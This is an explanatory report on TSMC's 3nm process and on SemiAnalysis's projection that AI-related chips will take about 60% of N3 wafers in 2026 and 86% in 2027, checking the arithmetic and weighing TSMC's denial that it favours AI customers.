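# SemiAnalysis on AI Chips Crowding Other Chips off TSMC's 3nm Process

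## How TSMC's 3nm process works and who used it before 2026

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) is the world's largest contract chipmaker. It makes chips that other companies design and sell, such as Apple's iPhone processors and Nvidia's AI chips. Its 3-nanometre process (N3) entered volume production at the end of 2022, and until 2026 most of its output went into phones and personal computers. On 12 March 2026, Chiam, Xie and Wang of the research firm SemiAnalysis projected in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* that AI-related chips would take 86% of N3 output in 2027, leaving very little for phone and PC chips.

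TSMC is a foundry, a company that makes chips for other companies. It has run this business since 1987 and sells no chips under its own name. Apple, Nvidia, Qualcomm and many other chip designers own no chip factories and rely on a foundry. According to its annual report, TSMC made 12,682 different products for 534 customers in 2025. High-performance computing (HPC) brought in 58% of its revenue that year and smartphones 29%. TSMC's HPC category includes PCs, tablets, game consoles and base stations as well as AI chips, so an Apple laptop processor falls into the same category as an Nvidia accelerator (a chip built to train or run AI models).

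### From wafer to packaged chip

Every chip begins as part of a wafer, a silicon disc 300 mm across. Machines lay a thin film on the disc, print a pattern on it with light, etch the pattern into the material, and repeat for the next layer. A recent process has about a thousand steps and takes months, so the industry counts wafer starts (discs entering the line) separately from finished chips. A customer who gets extra wafer starts in spring can't sell the resulting chips until later in the year.

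A saw then cuts the wafer into dies, the individual chips. One wafer holds several hundred dies the size of a phone processor, but only about 65 of the largest AI dies, which are roughly 800 square millimetres each. Every wafer has some faulty dies, and the share that works is called the yield. In the simplest model, faults land on the wafer at random and the yield is e^(−AD), where A is the area of the die and D is the number of faults per unit of area.

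*Apple-TSMC* (Kundojjala, Wong and colleagues, 2026), another SemiAnalysis article, put the N3 yield above 80% for a die of 150 square millimetres, about the size of Apple's basic Mac processor. A yield of 80% implies roughly 0.15 faults per square centimetre. At that rate, only about 30% of 800-square-millimetre dies would have no faults, though makers of big chips recover much of the loss by switching off the damaged part of a chip and selling it anyway. Small dies are safer on a new process, and SemiAnalysis gave this as the reason phone chips historically moved first.

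A bare die needs a package to connect it to power, memory and the circuit board. For iPhone processors, TSMC uses a method called InFO, which puts the memory directly on top of the processor and keeps the phone thin. AI accelerators need more elaborate packaging, for which TSMC uses CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). CoWoS places logic dies and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) side by side on a shared base. Each HBM stack consists of memory dies piled on top of one another, with very wide connections to the chip beside it. HBM comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron rather than TSMC.

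An accelerator with a finished N3 die still can't ship without HBM and CoWoS packaging. Phone processors need neither, and Kundojjala and colleagues noted that Apple and Nvidia do not currently compete for the same packaging lines. However, phone chips and accelerators do compete for TSMC's wafers.

### What "3nm" names

"3nm" is a label for a generation of manufacturing and doesn't correspond to any length on the chip. On N3E, the most widely adopted early version, neighbouring transistor gates are 48 nanometres apart and the finest wires are 23 nanometres apart, according to WikiChip Fuse's *TSMC N3, And Challenges Ahead* (2023). Samsung and Intel also use a "3" in their process names, but their processes have different dimensions. TSMC's 3nm process, N3, follows its 5nm process, N5, and precedes N2, which went into volume production in the fourth quarter of 2025 (Focus Taiwan, 2025).

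Chip designers want a new process generation because it fits more transistors into the same area and each one uses less energy. At the start of N3 production, TSMC (2022) advertised up to 1.6 times the logic density of N5 and 30–35% less power at the same speed. Lower power use gives phones longer battery life and lets data centres do more computation with a fixed supply of electricity.

The 1.6 applies only to logic, though. Chips also carry their own fast memory, SRAM, and an SRAM cell on N3E is exactly as large as on N5. For a typical chip that is half logic, 30% SRAM and 20% analog circuits, Patel and Ahmad (2022), in *TSMC’s 3nm Conundrum, Does It Even Make Sense?*, put the gain in density at about 1.3 times. They also estimated, partly from industry rumour, that an N3E wafer cost around 35% more than an N5 wafer. On those figures, a transistor on N3E cost about 1.04 times as much as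 one on N5 (1.35 / 1.3), whereas earlier generations had usually made transistors cheaper. A customer moving such a chip to N3E was paying for speed and lower power use, and a designer who didn't need those had a decent reason to stay on N5.

### The versions of N3

N3 is a family of processes, and the first version, which the industry now calls N3B, started badly. TSMC announced on 29 December 2022 that this version had entered volume production "with good yields", but a week earlier Patel and Ahmad had written that its yields were poor and that most customers would not pay its price.

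Much of the cost came from lithography, the printing step. TSMC prints the finest layers with extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, and on N3B some layers were so fine that they needed two exposures each. Patel and Ahmad estimated 25 EUV layers in all, as did WikiChip Fuse, which put that at nearly 80% more than on N5. Each exposure takes time on an expensive machine. In an article written before production began, SemiAnalysis assumed 30 to 35 exposures per wafer and calculated that ten EUV machines, at $150 million apiece, could handle only about 15,000 N3 wafers a month.

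It is unclear how low the early yields were. Brett Simpson, an analyst at Arete Research, estimated 55%, as cited in TechNode's *TSMC's 3nm yield rate reportedly just 55%* (2023). A month later, the news site The Information reported about 70%, according to TechNode's *TSMC to eat costs of defective 3nm chips under new agreement* (2023). Both figures are second-hand, and they don't necessarily conflict, since yield varies between chip designs and rises as the manufacturer gains experience.

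The payment terms may be better evidence than either number. Customers normally pay for whole wafers, including the faulty dies, but according to both accounts Apple paid only for working dies. TSMC would have had little reason to accept those terms if yields had been ordinary. 9to5Mac reported that TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, publicly told analysts that the process had "good yield" and that demand exceeded what TSMC could supply.

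TSMC developed N3E to fix problems with its original 3nm process. It relaxed the spacing and replaced three double-exposed layers with single exposures, which cut the estimated number of EUV layers from 25 to 19. If EUV machines were the only limit, the same machines could then process about a third more wafers. The changes sacrificed some density, as James pointed out in *TSMC Reveals 3nm Process Details*. Kevin Zhang, a TSMC vice president, said N3E would have higher yield and lower complexity than the original, in remarks quoted by Shilov (2023) in *TSMC Details 3nm Evolution*.

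N3B and N3E have different design rules, so a company that had designed circuits for one had to rework them for the other. Most customers waited for N3E and its cheaper wafers, as TechInsights' *N3E Will Be TSMC’s Main 3nm Node* had predicted.

Moving to the next version, N3P, was much easier because it keeps N3E's design rules, so customers can reuse their circuits. N3P is N3E shrunk optically by about 2%, which fits in 4% more transistors and gives either 5% more speed or 5–10% less power. Production began in the fourth quarter of 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's 3nm update* (2025), and TSMC describes its yields as comparable to N3E's. N3X, for processors that run at very high clock speeds, entered volume production in 2025, and TSMC expected to start volume production of N3C, a simplified and cheaper variant, in 2026. Forecasts of "N3" output usually include every version.

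### Who used N3 before 2026

Apple was the first to use the process. In September 2023 it introduced the A17 Pro, the processor in the iPhone 15 Pro, as "the industry's first 3-nanometer chip" (Apple, 2023). The Information had reported that Apple would get 3nm chips almost a year ahead of TSMC's other clients, and Kundojjala and colleagues put Apple's share of N3 at close to 100% at launch. 3nm chips made up 6% of TSMC's wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2023 (TSMC, 2023) and 20% a year later (TSMC, 2024).

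By the end of 2025, Apple had used N3 for three generations of iPhone processors (A17 to A19) and three of Mac processors (M3 to M5). SiliconANGLE's *Apple debuts refreshed MacBook Pro, iPad Pro powered by new M5 chip* (2025) reports that the M5 is made on N3P. Qualcomm and MediaTek, which both supply Android phone makers, used the N3 family too, Qualcomm for its Snapdragon 8 Elite series and MediaTek for its Dimensity phone chips. Intel has its own factories but used TSMC's N3 for its Lunar Lake and Arrow Lake PC processors.

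The Apple chips came from Fab 18 in Tainan, southern Taiwan. Kundojjala and colleagues called it essentially "Apple's fab", although they counted 45 customers there in 2025, up from 4 in 2020.

AI accelerators were mostly a generation behind. Nvidia built its Blackwell chips on 4NP, a custom process derived from the 5nm generation. But AMD had already put its MI350X on N3, and Google's seventh-generation TPU was in production on N3E during 2025. The main accelerator families moved to N3 more or less together in 2026, according to Chiam and colleagues, when other customers were already buying its wafers.

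### Capacity, utilisation and cleanroom

A factory's capacity is the number of wafers it can process in a month. TSMC doesn't publish this for individual processes. According to R&D World, it gives only a combined figure for its four largest sites, which was 12.74 million wafers in 2024, or a little over a million a month. Estimates for N3 alone come from outside the company. A 2023 TechNode article projected that N3 would reach 100,000 wafers a month by the end of that year. R&D World cited industry sources who expected about 125,000 a month at Fab 18 once all eight phases were running, but Fab 18 also makes 5nm chips, and it isn't clear how much of that capacity is for N3. Even if all of it were, it would come to 1.5 million wafers a year, less than a tenth of the roughly 17 million TSMC can process annually across all its factories.

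Utilisation is the number of wafers a line produces as a share of its rated capacity. It can exceed 100% because TSMC can run the tools harder than planned and send certain layers to another factory with spare machine time. Chiam and colleagues expected N3 utilisation to pass 100% in the second half of 2026.

Beyond that point, making more wafers requires more tools, and the tools need a cleanroom, the dust-free hall where chips are made. Each phase of Fab 18 has 58,000 square metres of cleanroom, about double that of a standard logic factory. Patel and Ahmad estimate that equipment makes up around 80% of a factory's initial cost, but none of it can be installed until the cleanroom is ready. A chipmaker that has run out of cleanroom space therefore can't end a shortage in a few months, however much its customers offer to pay. In the meantime, one customer's extra wafers have to come out of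 another's allocation (the share of output that TSMC commits to each customer).

### Who SemiAnalysis is

TSMC is silent about individual processes, which creates a market for outside estimates. SemiAnalysis, founded by Dylan Patel, is one of the firms that supply them. It publishes a newsletter with free and paid content and sells what it calls proprietary models of the industry, with separate models for foundry output, accelerators, memory and Apple's wafer demand. SemiAnalysis credits these models as the source of the charts in its March 2026 article.

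The forecasts are hard to check because the article gives results, such as the 86%, while the detailed assumptions behind them are in products that SemiAnalysis sells. At least once, the firm published a chart comparing first-year shipments of N3 and N5 with the vertical axis "kept confidential". SemiAnalysis also has a commercial interest in reporting a severe shortage, because the article advertises the models it uses to measure that shortage. But it has a commercial reason to be accurate too, since clients can stop paying for forecasts that are repeatedly wrong.

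The firm's record on N3 is respectable. In December 2022, Patel and Ahmad expected N3E to become the main version, and expected AMD, Qualcomm and MediaTek, among others, to adopt it or its successors, which is broadly what happened. But the firm is sometimes careless with numbers. Kundojjala and colleagues gave TSMC's 2025 CoWoS revenue as both $8.4 billion and $9.6 billion, and HPC's share of TSMC's revenue in early 2020 as both 36% and 30%. These inconsistencies are a reason to treat 86% as a rough figure, though they don't discredit the firm's view of where N3 wafers are going.

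## SemiAnalysis's projection and the arithmetic behind it

Chiam and colleagues began *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* with the demand for computing power. They wrote that Anthropic, which develops Claude, had added $6 billion of annualised revenue in February 2026 alone and would have added more with more chips. Rental prices were rising even for Nvidia's Hopper chips, then almost two generations old, and analysts' forecasts of Google's 2026 capital spending had roughly doubled. SemiAnalysis had asked every specialist AI cloud company it knew for a small cluster and found that all their capacity was taken.

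SemiAnalysis thought the big cloud companies would have spent even more if more chips had been available. Earlier in the AI boom, advanced packaging and electricity for data centres had been scarce. By March 2026, the firm thought the limit was now the capacity of the factories that make logic and memory chips, and it named N3 wafers as one of the biggest constraints, if not the biggest.

### Which AI chips moved to N3

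Nvidia was the largest new source of demand. Rubin, the successor to its 4NP Blackwell chips, uses N3P. Chiam and colleagues still expected Blackwell to outsell Rubin in 2026 because Blackwell's supply chain was more mature. But Rubin could use a lot of wafers that year, since TSMC finishes the wafers well before Nvidia sells the chips. In its *Methodology*, the research group Epoch AI assumes a gap of about ten weeks between a finished logic wafer and the sale of the accelerator. With that gap, about three-quarters of the accelerator wafers that TSMC finishes in the last quarter of 2026 would go into products sold in 2027.

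Google designs its own accelerators, called TPUs, with Broadcom as its engineering partner. It had already moved from 5nm to N3E with TPU v7, and the TPU v8 variants stay on N3. The main change in 2026 was that Google ordered far more TPUs for itself and for outside customers such as Anthropic.

Amazon made a similar move a little later, from 5nm for Trainium2 to N3P for Trainium3. Trainium3 wafers started entering production in early 2026, and SemiAnalysis expected a large rise in output in the second half of the year.

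AMD's MI400, the successor to the MI350X, uses N2 for its compute tiles and N3 for the tiles that SemiAnalysis labels AID and MID. So AMD was starting to move its most demanding silicon off N3 just as Nvidia and Amazon were moving to it. Meta's MTIA accelerators were also moving to N3, but in much smaller numbers.

Following Chiam and colleagues, The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines* listed Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD as all moving to N3 in 2026. This slightly oversimplifies the timing, because Epoch AI's 2025 data already counted AMD's MI350 and Google's TPU v7 as 3nm chips. The newcomers in 2026 were Nvidia's Rubin and Amazon's Trainium3. Even so, Nvidia's arrival and Google's larger orders would have been enough to cause a surge in demand.

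An AI data centre needs many chips besides accelerators, and several of those moved to N3 too. Nvidia's Vera, the general-purpose processor that sits beside Rubin, uses N3P for all its silicon. The N3 demand from a rack of Rubin accelerators therefore includes its processors and the NVLink 6 switch chips that connect the accelerators to one another. Chiam and colleagues listed two more N3 switch chips, Tomahawk 6 and Spectrum 6, which carry traffic between racks.

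The optical links that carry data out of a rack also need a signal-processing chip at each end of the fibre to clean up the signal. Rubin has 1.6 terabits per second of external network bandwidth per accelerator, equal to eight lanes of 200 gigabits per second. Chiam and colleagues expected Rubin to start the adoption of 3nm signal processors for such lanes.

Dylan Patel, SemiAnalysis's founder, gave the same account on the Dwarkesh Podcast a day after the article appeared. He expected most of Nvidia's processors, switches and networking chips to be on 3nm by the end of 2026.

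### What the 60% and the 86% measure

Chiam and colleagues projected that AI-related chips would take just under 60% of N3 output in 2026, with most of the rest going to phone chips and CPUs. For 2027 they projected an AI share of 86%, "nearly entirely squeezing out smartphone and CPU wafers". They expected N3 utilisation to exceed 100% in the second half of 2026 but didn't say by how much.

These percentages are shares of wafers. AI chips make up a much smaller share of the chips produced because their dies are so large. Suppose every AI wafer held 65 dies of 800 square millimetres and every other wafer held about 640 dies of 100 square millimetres. AI chips would then take 60% of the wafers in 2026 but make up only about 13% of the dies. Even with 86% of the wafers, they would make up less than 40% of the dies. Real AI wafers also carry smaller dies, so the true shares are higher, but N3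 could well be producing more small chips than large ones in 2027.

They are also shares of N3 alone. N3's capacity of about 2 million wafers a year is roughly an eighth of TSMC's total. The projection doesn't cover the phone and PC chips that TSMC makes on N2 or on older processes. The Decoder's headline is misleading here, because TSMC's most advanced production process by then was N2.

The Decoder's opening sentence also attributed the 86% to "AI accelerators", but SemiAnalysis's figure covers accelerators, their host processors and networking chips. The opening therefore overstated the accelerators' share, though it's unclear by how much, because the free part of the March article doesn't break the 86% down by chip type. The Decoder used the correct term, "AI-related wafers", further down.

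On the podcast, the host, Dwarkesh Patel, said that by SemiAnalysis's figures Nvidia would have more than 70% of N3 by 2027, "or around that area". Dylan Patel didn't correct him and said that Nvidia was getting the majority of supply. If both the 70% and the 86% are right, Google, Amazon, AMD, Meta and the other makers of AI networking chips would share 16% at most. That seems low for a group that includes Google's fast-growing TPU programme. The 70% was also quoted from memory in conversation, so it deserves less weight than the 86%.

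It is also unclear exactly which chips belong in the category. Amazon's Graviton, a general-purpose server processor, is made on 3nm, according to Dylan Patel. A Graviton chip that runs ordinary websites presumably counts as a CPU outside the AI total, while the same chip beside a Trainium accelerator might count inside it. TrendForce reported that TSMC's chief executive has also listed the base dies of high-bandwidth memory among the uses of its 3nm technology, but SemiAnalysis doesn't mention them in its short definition.

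The 2027 figure is also ambiguous. Chiam and colleagues wrote that they modelled AI *demand* as 86% of N3 *output*, which could mean either the wafers AI customers will want or the wafers they will get. The two differ in a shortage, and the same article predicts that TSMC won't be able to meet all demand for two years. If TSMC gave AI customers fewer wafers than they asked for, their share would be below 86%. SemiAnalysis probably meant the share AI chips would get, because it later described them as "taking" about 86% of the wafers.

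### How SemiAnalysis calculates the shares

AI chips' share of N3 wafers is the number of wafers they need divided by the total number of N3 wafers. To estimate the number needed for each kind of chip, an analyst multiplies expected unit sales by the number of dies in each unit, then divides by the number of usable dies on a wafer.

The totals come from SemiAnalysis's *Foundry Industry Model*. SemiAnalysis estimates the capacity of each manufacturing process by tracking factory construction and estimating how many wafers each machine can handle. It compares the results with company filings, customs data, and chip designers' revenue, costs and inventories. The firm says it tests every forecast against reported results before the next quarterly release.

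The accelerator wafer estimates come from a different product, the Accelerator & HBM Model. An error in either model changes the shares. For example, if the true number of usable dies per wafer were 10% higher than the accelerator model assumed, AI chips would need about 9% fewer wafers and their 60% share would drop to about 55%.

The free part of the March article gives the 60% and 86% figures without error ranges. Newsletter subscribers can also read the paid part, which covers data centres and electricity. Their subscription doesn't include SemiAnalysis's models, which are for institutional clients.

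TSMC publishes N3's share of its wafer revenue every quarter, so anyone with a reasonable estimate of the wafer price can check the forecast total of N3 wafers. They can't check the AI share this way, because it depends on how TSMC divides those wafers among its customers, which TSMC doesn't publish.

An estimate by Epoch AI supports SemiAnalysis's wafer total for 2025. Epoch AI divided TSMC's quarterly 3nm revenue by an assumed price of $20,000 a wafer and got 244,000, 302,000, 332,000 and 400,000 wafers for the four quarters. SemiAnalysis had estimated about 215,000, 285,000, 300,000 and 385,000. Epoch AI's total for the year is 1.28 million wafers, 8% more than SemiAnalysis's 1.19 million.

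Epoch AI pointed out that a higher average price would explain the gap. Dividing the same revenue by SemiAnalysis's wafer counts gives roughly $21,000 to $23,000 per wafer. In two of the quarters, the result is slightly above Epoch AI's range of $17,000 to $22,000. Neither firm can see TSMC's prices, but an 8% disagreement on the total wouldn't change the overall conclusion.

### Checking the 2026 figure

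The March article contains one absolute number that outsiders can use to check the projection. SemiAnalysis estimated that phone chips would account for 437,000 N3 wafer starts in 2026, in a passage about how many more AI chips might be made if phone sales weakened. With the total number of N3 wafer starts, readers can calculate the phone share and how much is left for other non-AI chips.

TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight* (2026) put N3 capacity at 160,000 to 175,000 wafers a month in the second quarter of 2026. Sohail's *TSMC's 3nm Wafer Supply Remains Constrained For AI Customers* (2026) gave the same range and credited the Taiwanese newspaper Commercial Times, so the two articles probably share one source. This range equals 1.92 to 2.10 million wafers a year.

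The 437,000 phone wafers are then 21–23% of the total. AI chips take just under 60%, which leaves 17–19%, or roughly 330,000 to 400,000 wafers, for PC processors and everything else.

Other capacity estimates change the result somewhat. Zeng (2026), of the research firm IDC, reported in March that TSMC had raised its 3nm target to 165,000 wafers a month. TrendForce's *TSMC 3nm Monthly Wafer Starts to Hit 180K by Early 4Q26* (2026) cited a Taiwanese press report of nearly 150,000 a month in the first half of the year and 180,000 by early in the fourth quarter. The newsletter Global Semi Research put 2026 capacity at 200,000, which may be an end-of-year figure. The lowest case in the table assumes no growth after the last quarter of 2025.

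| Basis for 2026 output | Wafers in the year | Phone share | Left for other non-AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis's last quarter of 2025, as cited by Epoch AI, times four | 1.54 million | 28% | 12% |
| TrendForce, assuming 165,000 a month in the third quarter | 1.94 million | 23% | 17% |
| TechNode, 160,000–175,000 a month | 1.92–2.10 million | 21–23% | 17–19% |
| Zeng, 165,000 a month | 1.98 million | 22% | 18% |
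| Global Semi Research, 200,000 a month all year | 2.40 million | 18% | 22% |

None of these cases contradicts SemiAnalysis. To do so, phones would have to take more than 40% of N3, which would mean a total below 1.1 million wafers, less than TSMC made in 2025. The test is therefore weak. It also compares capacity with wafer starts and output, which can differ by several per cent, especially when TSMC runs its lines beyond their rated capacity.

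A wafer holds about 330 working dies the size of Apple's basic Mac processor, so the remaining 330,000 to 400,000 wafers would make 110 to 130 million of them. That is probably more than Macs and Intel's N3 chips alone would use, so some of the wafers may go to larger dies or to server processors such as Graviton.

It is less clear that AI companies could use so many wafers in 2026. Sixty per cent of 1.92 to 2.10 million N3 wafers is about 1.15 to 1.26 million. Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used about 12% of the world's 3.2 to 3.5 million 3–5nm logic wafers for their accelerators in 2025, or around 400,000. SemiAnalysis's projection therefore implies about three times as many AI wafers on N3 alone, in addition to those that Blackwell still needed on the older process.

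Part of the jump comes from differences in what the two estimates count. Epoch AI left out the host processors and networking chips that SemiAnalysis includes. Epoch AI's estimate also covers wafers finished between roughly September 2024 and August 2025, so it misses the growth of late 2025. Some of SemiAnalysis's 2026 wafers go into products for 2027. Even so, the AI industry's use of wafers would have to grow very fast to match the projection.

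Dylan Patel said on the podcast that, as a rule of thumb, a gigawatt of Rubin data-centre capacity needs about 55,000 3nm wafers. If all the AI wafers went into Rubin systems, they would be enough for 21 to 23 gigawatts. He also said that OpenAI, one of the largest buyers, was growing from two gigawatts to more than six during 2026. Five customers expanding as fast as OpenAI could use all the wafers, so the 60% is high but not absurd. This is a rough estimate, because many of the wafers go to TPUs and Trainium, which need different amounts of silicon per gigawatt.

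### What 86% implies for 2027

A falling share doesn't have to mean fewer wafers. If TSMC made enough extra N3 wafers, AI could take 86% of them and phone and PC makers would still get as many as before. The necessary growth is easy to work out. Non-AI chips have 40% of N3 output in 2026 and 14% in 2027, so the number of non-AI wafers stays the same only if

total output in 2027 / total output in 2026 = 0.40 / 0.14 ≈ 2.9.

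From a base of 2 million wafers, TSMC would need to make about 5.7 million in 2027, or nearly 480,000 a month. Global Semi Research expected N3 capacity to reach 250,000 wafers a month in 2027, up 25% from 200,000 in 2026. Annual output could grow faster, because capacity was still rising during 2026. If the monthly average rose from about 160,000 wafers in 2026 to 225,000 in 2027, output would grow 40%.

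If N3 output grows 25–40%, TSMC would make 2.5 to 2.8 million N3 wafers in 2027. The 14% share for non-AI chips would be 350,000 to 390,000 wafers, down from 800,000 in 2026. **So SemiAnalysis's projection implies that the number of N3 wafers for phones, PCs and other non-AI products falls by a little more than half in 2027.** Phones alone got 437,000 in 2026, and they would get fewer in 2027 even if every other non-AI product left N3.

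AI chips' use of wafers would meanwhile rise from about 1.2 million to between 2.2 and 2.4 million. New capacity would supply half to two-thirds of the increase, and the rest would be wafers that other customers had used in 2026. Chiam and colleagues attributed this shift partly to phone makers' planned moves to N2 and partly to the shortage, which they thought was speeding up those moves. The percentages can't show how much each cause contributed.

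The number of N3 wafers going to non-AI chips may have already started falling in 2026. SemiAnalysis counted about 1.19 million N3 wafers in 2025, and Dylan Patel said that Apple had the "vast majority" of 3nm that year. The projected non-AI share of 40% for 2026 is 770,000 to 840,000 wafers. Other customers were therefore getting fewer wafers in 2026, even though TSMC's N3 total had grown by well over half, unless AI chips already had around a third of N3 in 2025, which is hard to reconcile with Patel's remark.

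A small error in the 86% would matter a lot to phone and PC makers. If AI took 80% of the 2.5 million wafers instead, other customers would get 500,000 rather than 350,000, and their decline from 2026 would be 38% rather than 56%. The total for Nvidia and the other AI customers would be only 7% lower. The projection has no error range, which is a bigger problem for planning phone production than for forecasting the supply of accelerators.

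### SemiAnalysis's later statements

SemiAnalysis doesn't appear to have publicly revised the 86% as of early December 2026. The firm repeated "roughly 60%" for 2026 and "about 86%" for 2027 in a later series of posts on X, and called the shift a "regime change". PulseAugur, a news aggregator with AI-written summaries, collected the posts in *AI hardware bottleneck shifts to memory, consuming most advanced wafers*. That headline is wrong to present memory as the user of the advanced wafers, because the N3 figures in the posts were about AI's demand for logic.

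In *Intel Should Raise Capital*, published on 11 June, Doug, Kundojjala and Patel (2026) referred to "the great N3 shortage" and expected Intel's factories to take some of the excess demand. They linked to the March article but gave no new percentage. SemiAnalysis updates its foundry model every quarter, so its institutional clients may well have newer figures.

Later outside reports confirm the shortage but not the split. In mid-September, Chen (2026), in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*, reported that 3nm capacity was still short and that Amazon's chip unit had obtained more of it. Chen's supply-chain sources still named Apple and Nvidia as the dominant users of TSMC's advanced processes and packaging. Those processes include N2 as well as N3, so Apple could remain a dominant user overall while its share of N3 shrank.

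Supply has also changed since March. TrendForce reported that output would reach 180,000 wafers a month early in the fourth quarter, two to three months ahead of market expectations. If SemiAnalysis had assumed slower growth, its 86% figure for AI's share could change depending on who got the extra wafers. The share would rise if Nvidia, Google and Amazon took nearly all of them, and fall if TSMC gave more than 14% to phone and PC makers.

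## TSMC's position that it favours no customer

When customers want more N3 wafers than TSMC can make, some get fewer than they want. Chiam and colleagues called TSMC a "kingmaker" and wrote that in 2026 it was giving AI customers clear priority over consumer electronics. Five weeks later, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told analysts that capacity was tight but "we do not pick-and-choose or play favorites among our customers" (company transcript, *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026).

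SemiAnalysis gave several reasons for TSMC to prefer AI customers. Accelerators have large dies and complicated packaging, so they sell for more. AI had produced most of TSMC's growth, and the big AI labs had committed to buying computing power for years ahead. The phone and PC markets had little room for growth.

These reasons explain why TSMC might favour AI customers, but they don't show that it did. In their discussion of N3, Chiam and colleagues don't name any phone or PC company whose order TSMC refused or cut. The point about large dies is also weaker than it looks, because TSMC normally charges by the wafer, so most of the benefit of an AI chip's high price goes to Nvidia or another designer. TSMC does get a packaging order from an AI customer on top of the wafers. On the lower of two figures from Kundojjala and colleagues, CoWoS brought in $8.4 billion in 2025, compared with about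 $3.5 billion for the InFO packaging that Apple uses.

### How AI's share could rise without favouritism

Wei made the remark at the end of a passage about making more N3 wafers. TSMC doesn't usually add capacity to a process that has reached its planned size, but it was making an exception for N3. It was building new factories, converting 5nm tools to 3nm and getting more wafers out of its existing lines. Wei said TSMC was doing this to support all its customers "across all platforms", meaning phones and cars as well as data centres.

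The best argument for TSMC's position is that it plans capacity around what customers say they will need over several years. AI companies are growing much faster than phone companies, so they order most of the new wafers, and their share rises even if every phone company gets all it asked for. When an analyst asked which applications had convinced TSMC to expand N3, Wei named AI and high-performance computing. Many of the extra wafers wouldn't exist without AI demand, so phone companies have little reason to complain that AI customers get them.

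This argument doesn't cover the wafers that SemiAnalysis projects AI companies will take from other customers in 2027. But even that shift could happen without favouritism. Suppose TSMC makes 100 N3 wafers in one year, with 60 going to phone companies and 40 to AI companies. The next year it makes 120. Phone companies order 60 again, while AI companies order 120. TSMC then has orders for 180 wafers, 60 more than it can fill.

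| How TSMC divides the 120 wafers | Phone wafers | AI wafers | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every customer keeps what it had, and AI gets the new wafers | 60 | 60 | 50% |
| Every customer gets two-thirds of its order | 40 | 80 | 67% |
| AI orders come first | 0 | 120 | 100% |

If TSMC fills two-thirds of every customer's order, it favours nobody, but phone companies still get a third fewer wafers than they ordered. So neither a rising AI share nor a falling number of phone wafers proves favouritism.

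The fill rate, the share of its order that each customer receives, would be better evidence. If AI companies got 90% of what they ordered and phone companies with equally firm orders got 50%, TSMC would be favouring AI. Order dates would show whether TSMC let a late AI order displace an earlier phone order. It would also help to know whether phone companies cut their orders before or after TSMC warned them of a shortage. TSMC doesn't publish any of this.

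Indirect evidence on timing gives little support to TSMC's position. Kundojjala and colleagues wrote that TSMC knew Apple's orders three years in advance, while Chiam and colleagues wrote that the surge in AI demand had caught TSMC "flat-footed". If both are right, a lot of AI demand arrived after Apple had made its plans, so AI customers can't have gained their share simply by ordering first.

Faster growth is a more plausible explanation, and firmer commitments may have played a part. A customer that pays in advance, or agrees to pay for wafers it doesn't use, gives TSMC a good reason to reserve capacity for it. It would be hard to call this favouritism if phone companies could have had the same terms. However, the commitments SemiAnalysis cited are the AI labs' promises to buy computing power, largely from cloud companies. These promises make future demand for wafers more likely but don't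 oblige anyone to buy wafers from TSMC.

### How TSMC judges what customers ask for

TSMC can't simply give every customer the same fraction of its order, because customers would learn to exaggerate how much they need. A company that doubled its order would get twice as many wafers.

Wei discussed this problem in July on TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). He said he believed every customer was telling him the truth, but "all the truth together is not a truth". He explained that chief executives have to be aggressive, so their forecasts add up to more than the market can use. TSMC therefore makes its own estimate, which Wei admitted might be wrong. It also talks to the cloud companies that buy its customers' chips, and checks the buildings and racks of AI data centres to make sure its chips won't end up in storage.

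By October, TSMC was sending its own teams to check construction and power supply at data centres in the United States. Wei said the results were good so far, according to the Chinese transcript in 张's *台积电法说会* (an article on the financial news site Wallstreetcn). He also said TSMC was expanding to meet its own assessment of demand, which may be lower than what customers ask for.

These checks make Wei's April statement harder to interpret. He may have meant that TSMC applies the same tests to every customer. He can't have meant that it has no say in who gets wafers, because it doesn't fill orders automatically. AI companies would do well on such tests in 2026, because their sales were growing and TSMC could see their data centres being built. Phone companies would do worse, since Wei was telling investors that rising component prices were hurting consumer markets. A phone company whose forecast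 TSMC marked down would lose wafers whether the reason was favouritism or a fair reading of the phone market.

On this reading, Wei and SemiAnalysis disagree less than they seem to, because Wei was talking about individual customers and SemiAnalysis about whole industries. TSMC could treat Apple and Nvidia by the same rules and still send most of its wafers to AI, if those rules reward growth.

Wei was more specific about allocation in July, when Laura Chen, an analyst at Citigroup, asked how he saw the growth of different kinds of AI chip. He replied that TSMC was working with customers to allocate wafers so as to balance CPUs, GPUs and XPUs (an industry term for accelerators, here mainly those that companies such as Google design for themselves). This makes sense, since accelerators need CPUs beside them. It also means that TSMC helps decide which chips its wafers become. But Wei was answering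 a question about AI chips, and he didn't say how TSMC divides wafers between AI and phones.

Wei described the N3 expansion in much the same words in his prepared remarks in July and October as he had in April, but both times he left out the sentence about not playing favourites. That sentence is the only explicit denial of favouritism in his prepared remarks on N3 from these three calls. Its omission may not mean anything.

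### Loyal customers

In March, the Taiwanese technology newspaper DIGITIMES gave a third account. According to TechSpot's *TSMC 3nm capacity now reserved biggest customers only*, it reported that TSMC was putting a small group of "loyal" clients first and that many other companies couldn't get any capacity. Zuhair, who covered the same report for the hardware site Wccftech in *TSMC's 3nm Chip Capacity Has Become So Constrained…*, named Apple and Nvidia as major 3nm clients and argued that the shortage helped them by holding back their competitors.

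If TSMC allocates wafers by customer loyalty, Apple keeps its supply even though it makes phones and PCs, and a new AI chip company has to wait. That would also be favouritism, but of a different kind from the one SemiAnalysis described. There is little evidence that TSMC does this, since both articles rely on one DIGITIMES report.

TechNode's *TSMC faces broad 3nm capacity shortage fueling supply chain battle* (2026), another article from March, supports the idea that being in the AI business wasn't enough to secure 3nm supply. It described Amazon and Microsoft as scrambling for 3nm orders along with the leading GPU and CPU designers. Some chip companies had become reluctant to accept orders from their own customers because they weren't sure of getting the wafers. If TSMC simply served AI companies first, Amazon and Microsoft should have had less to worry about, though in a severe shortage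 even the customers served first may not get everything they order.

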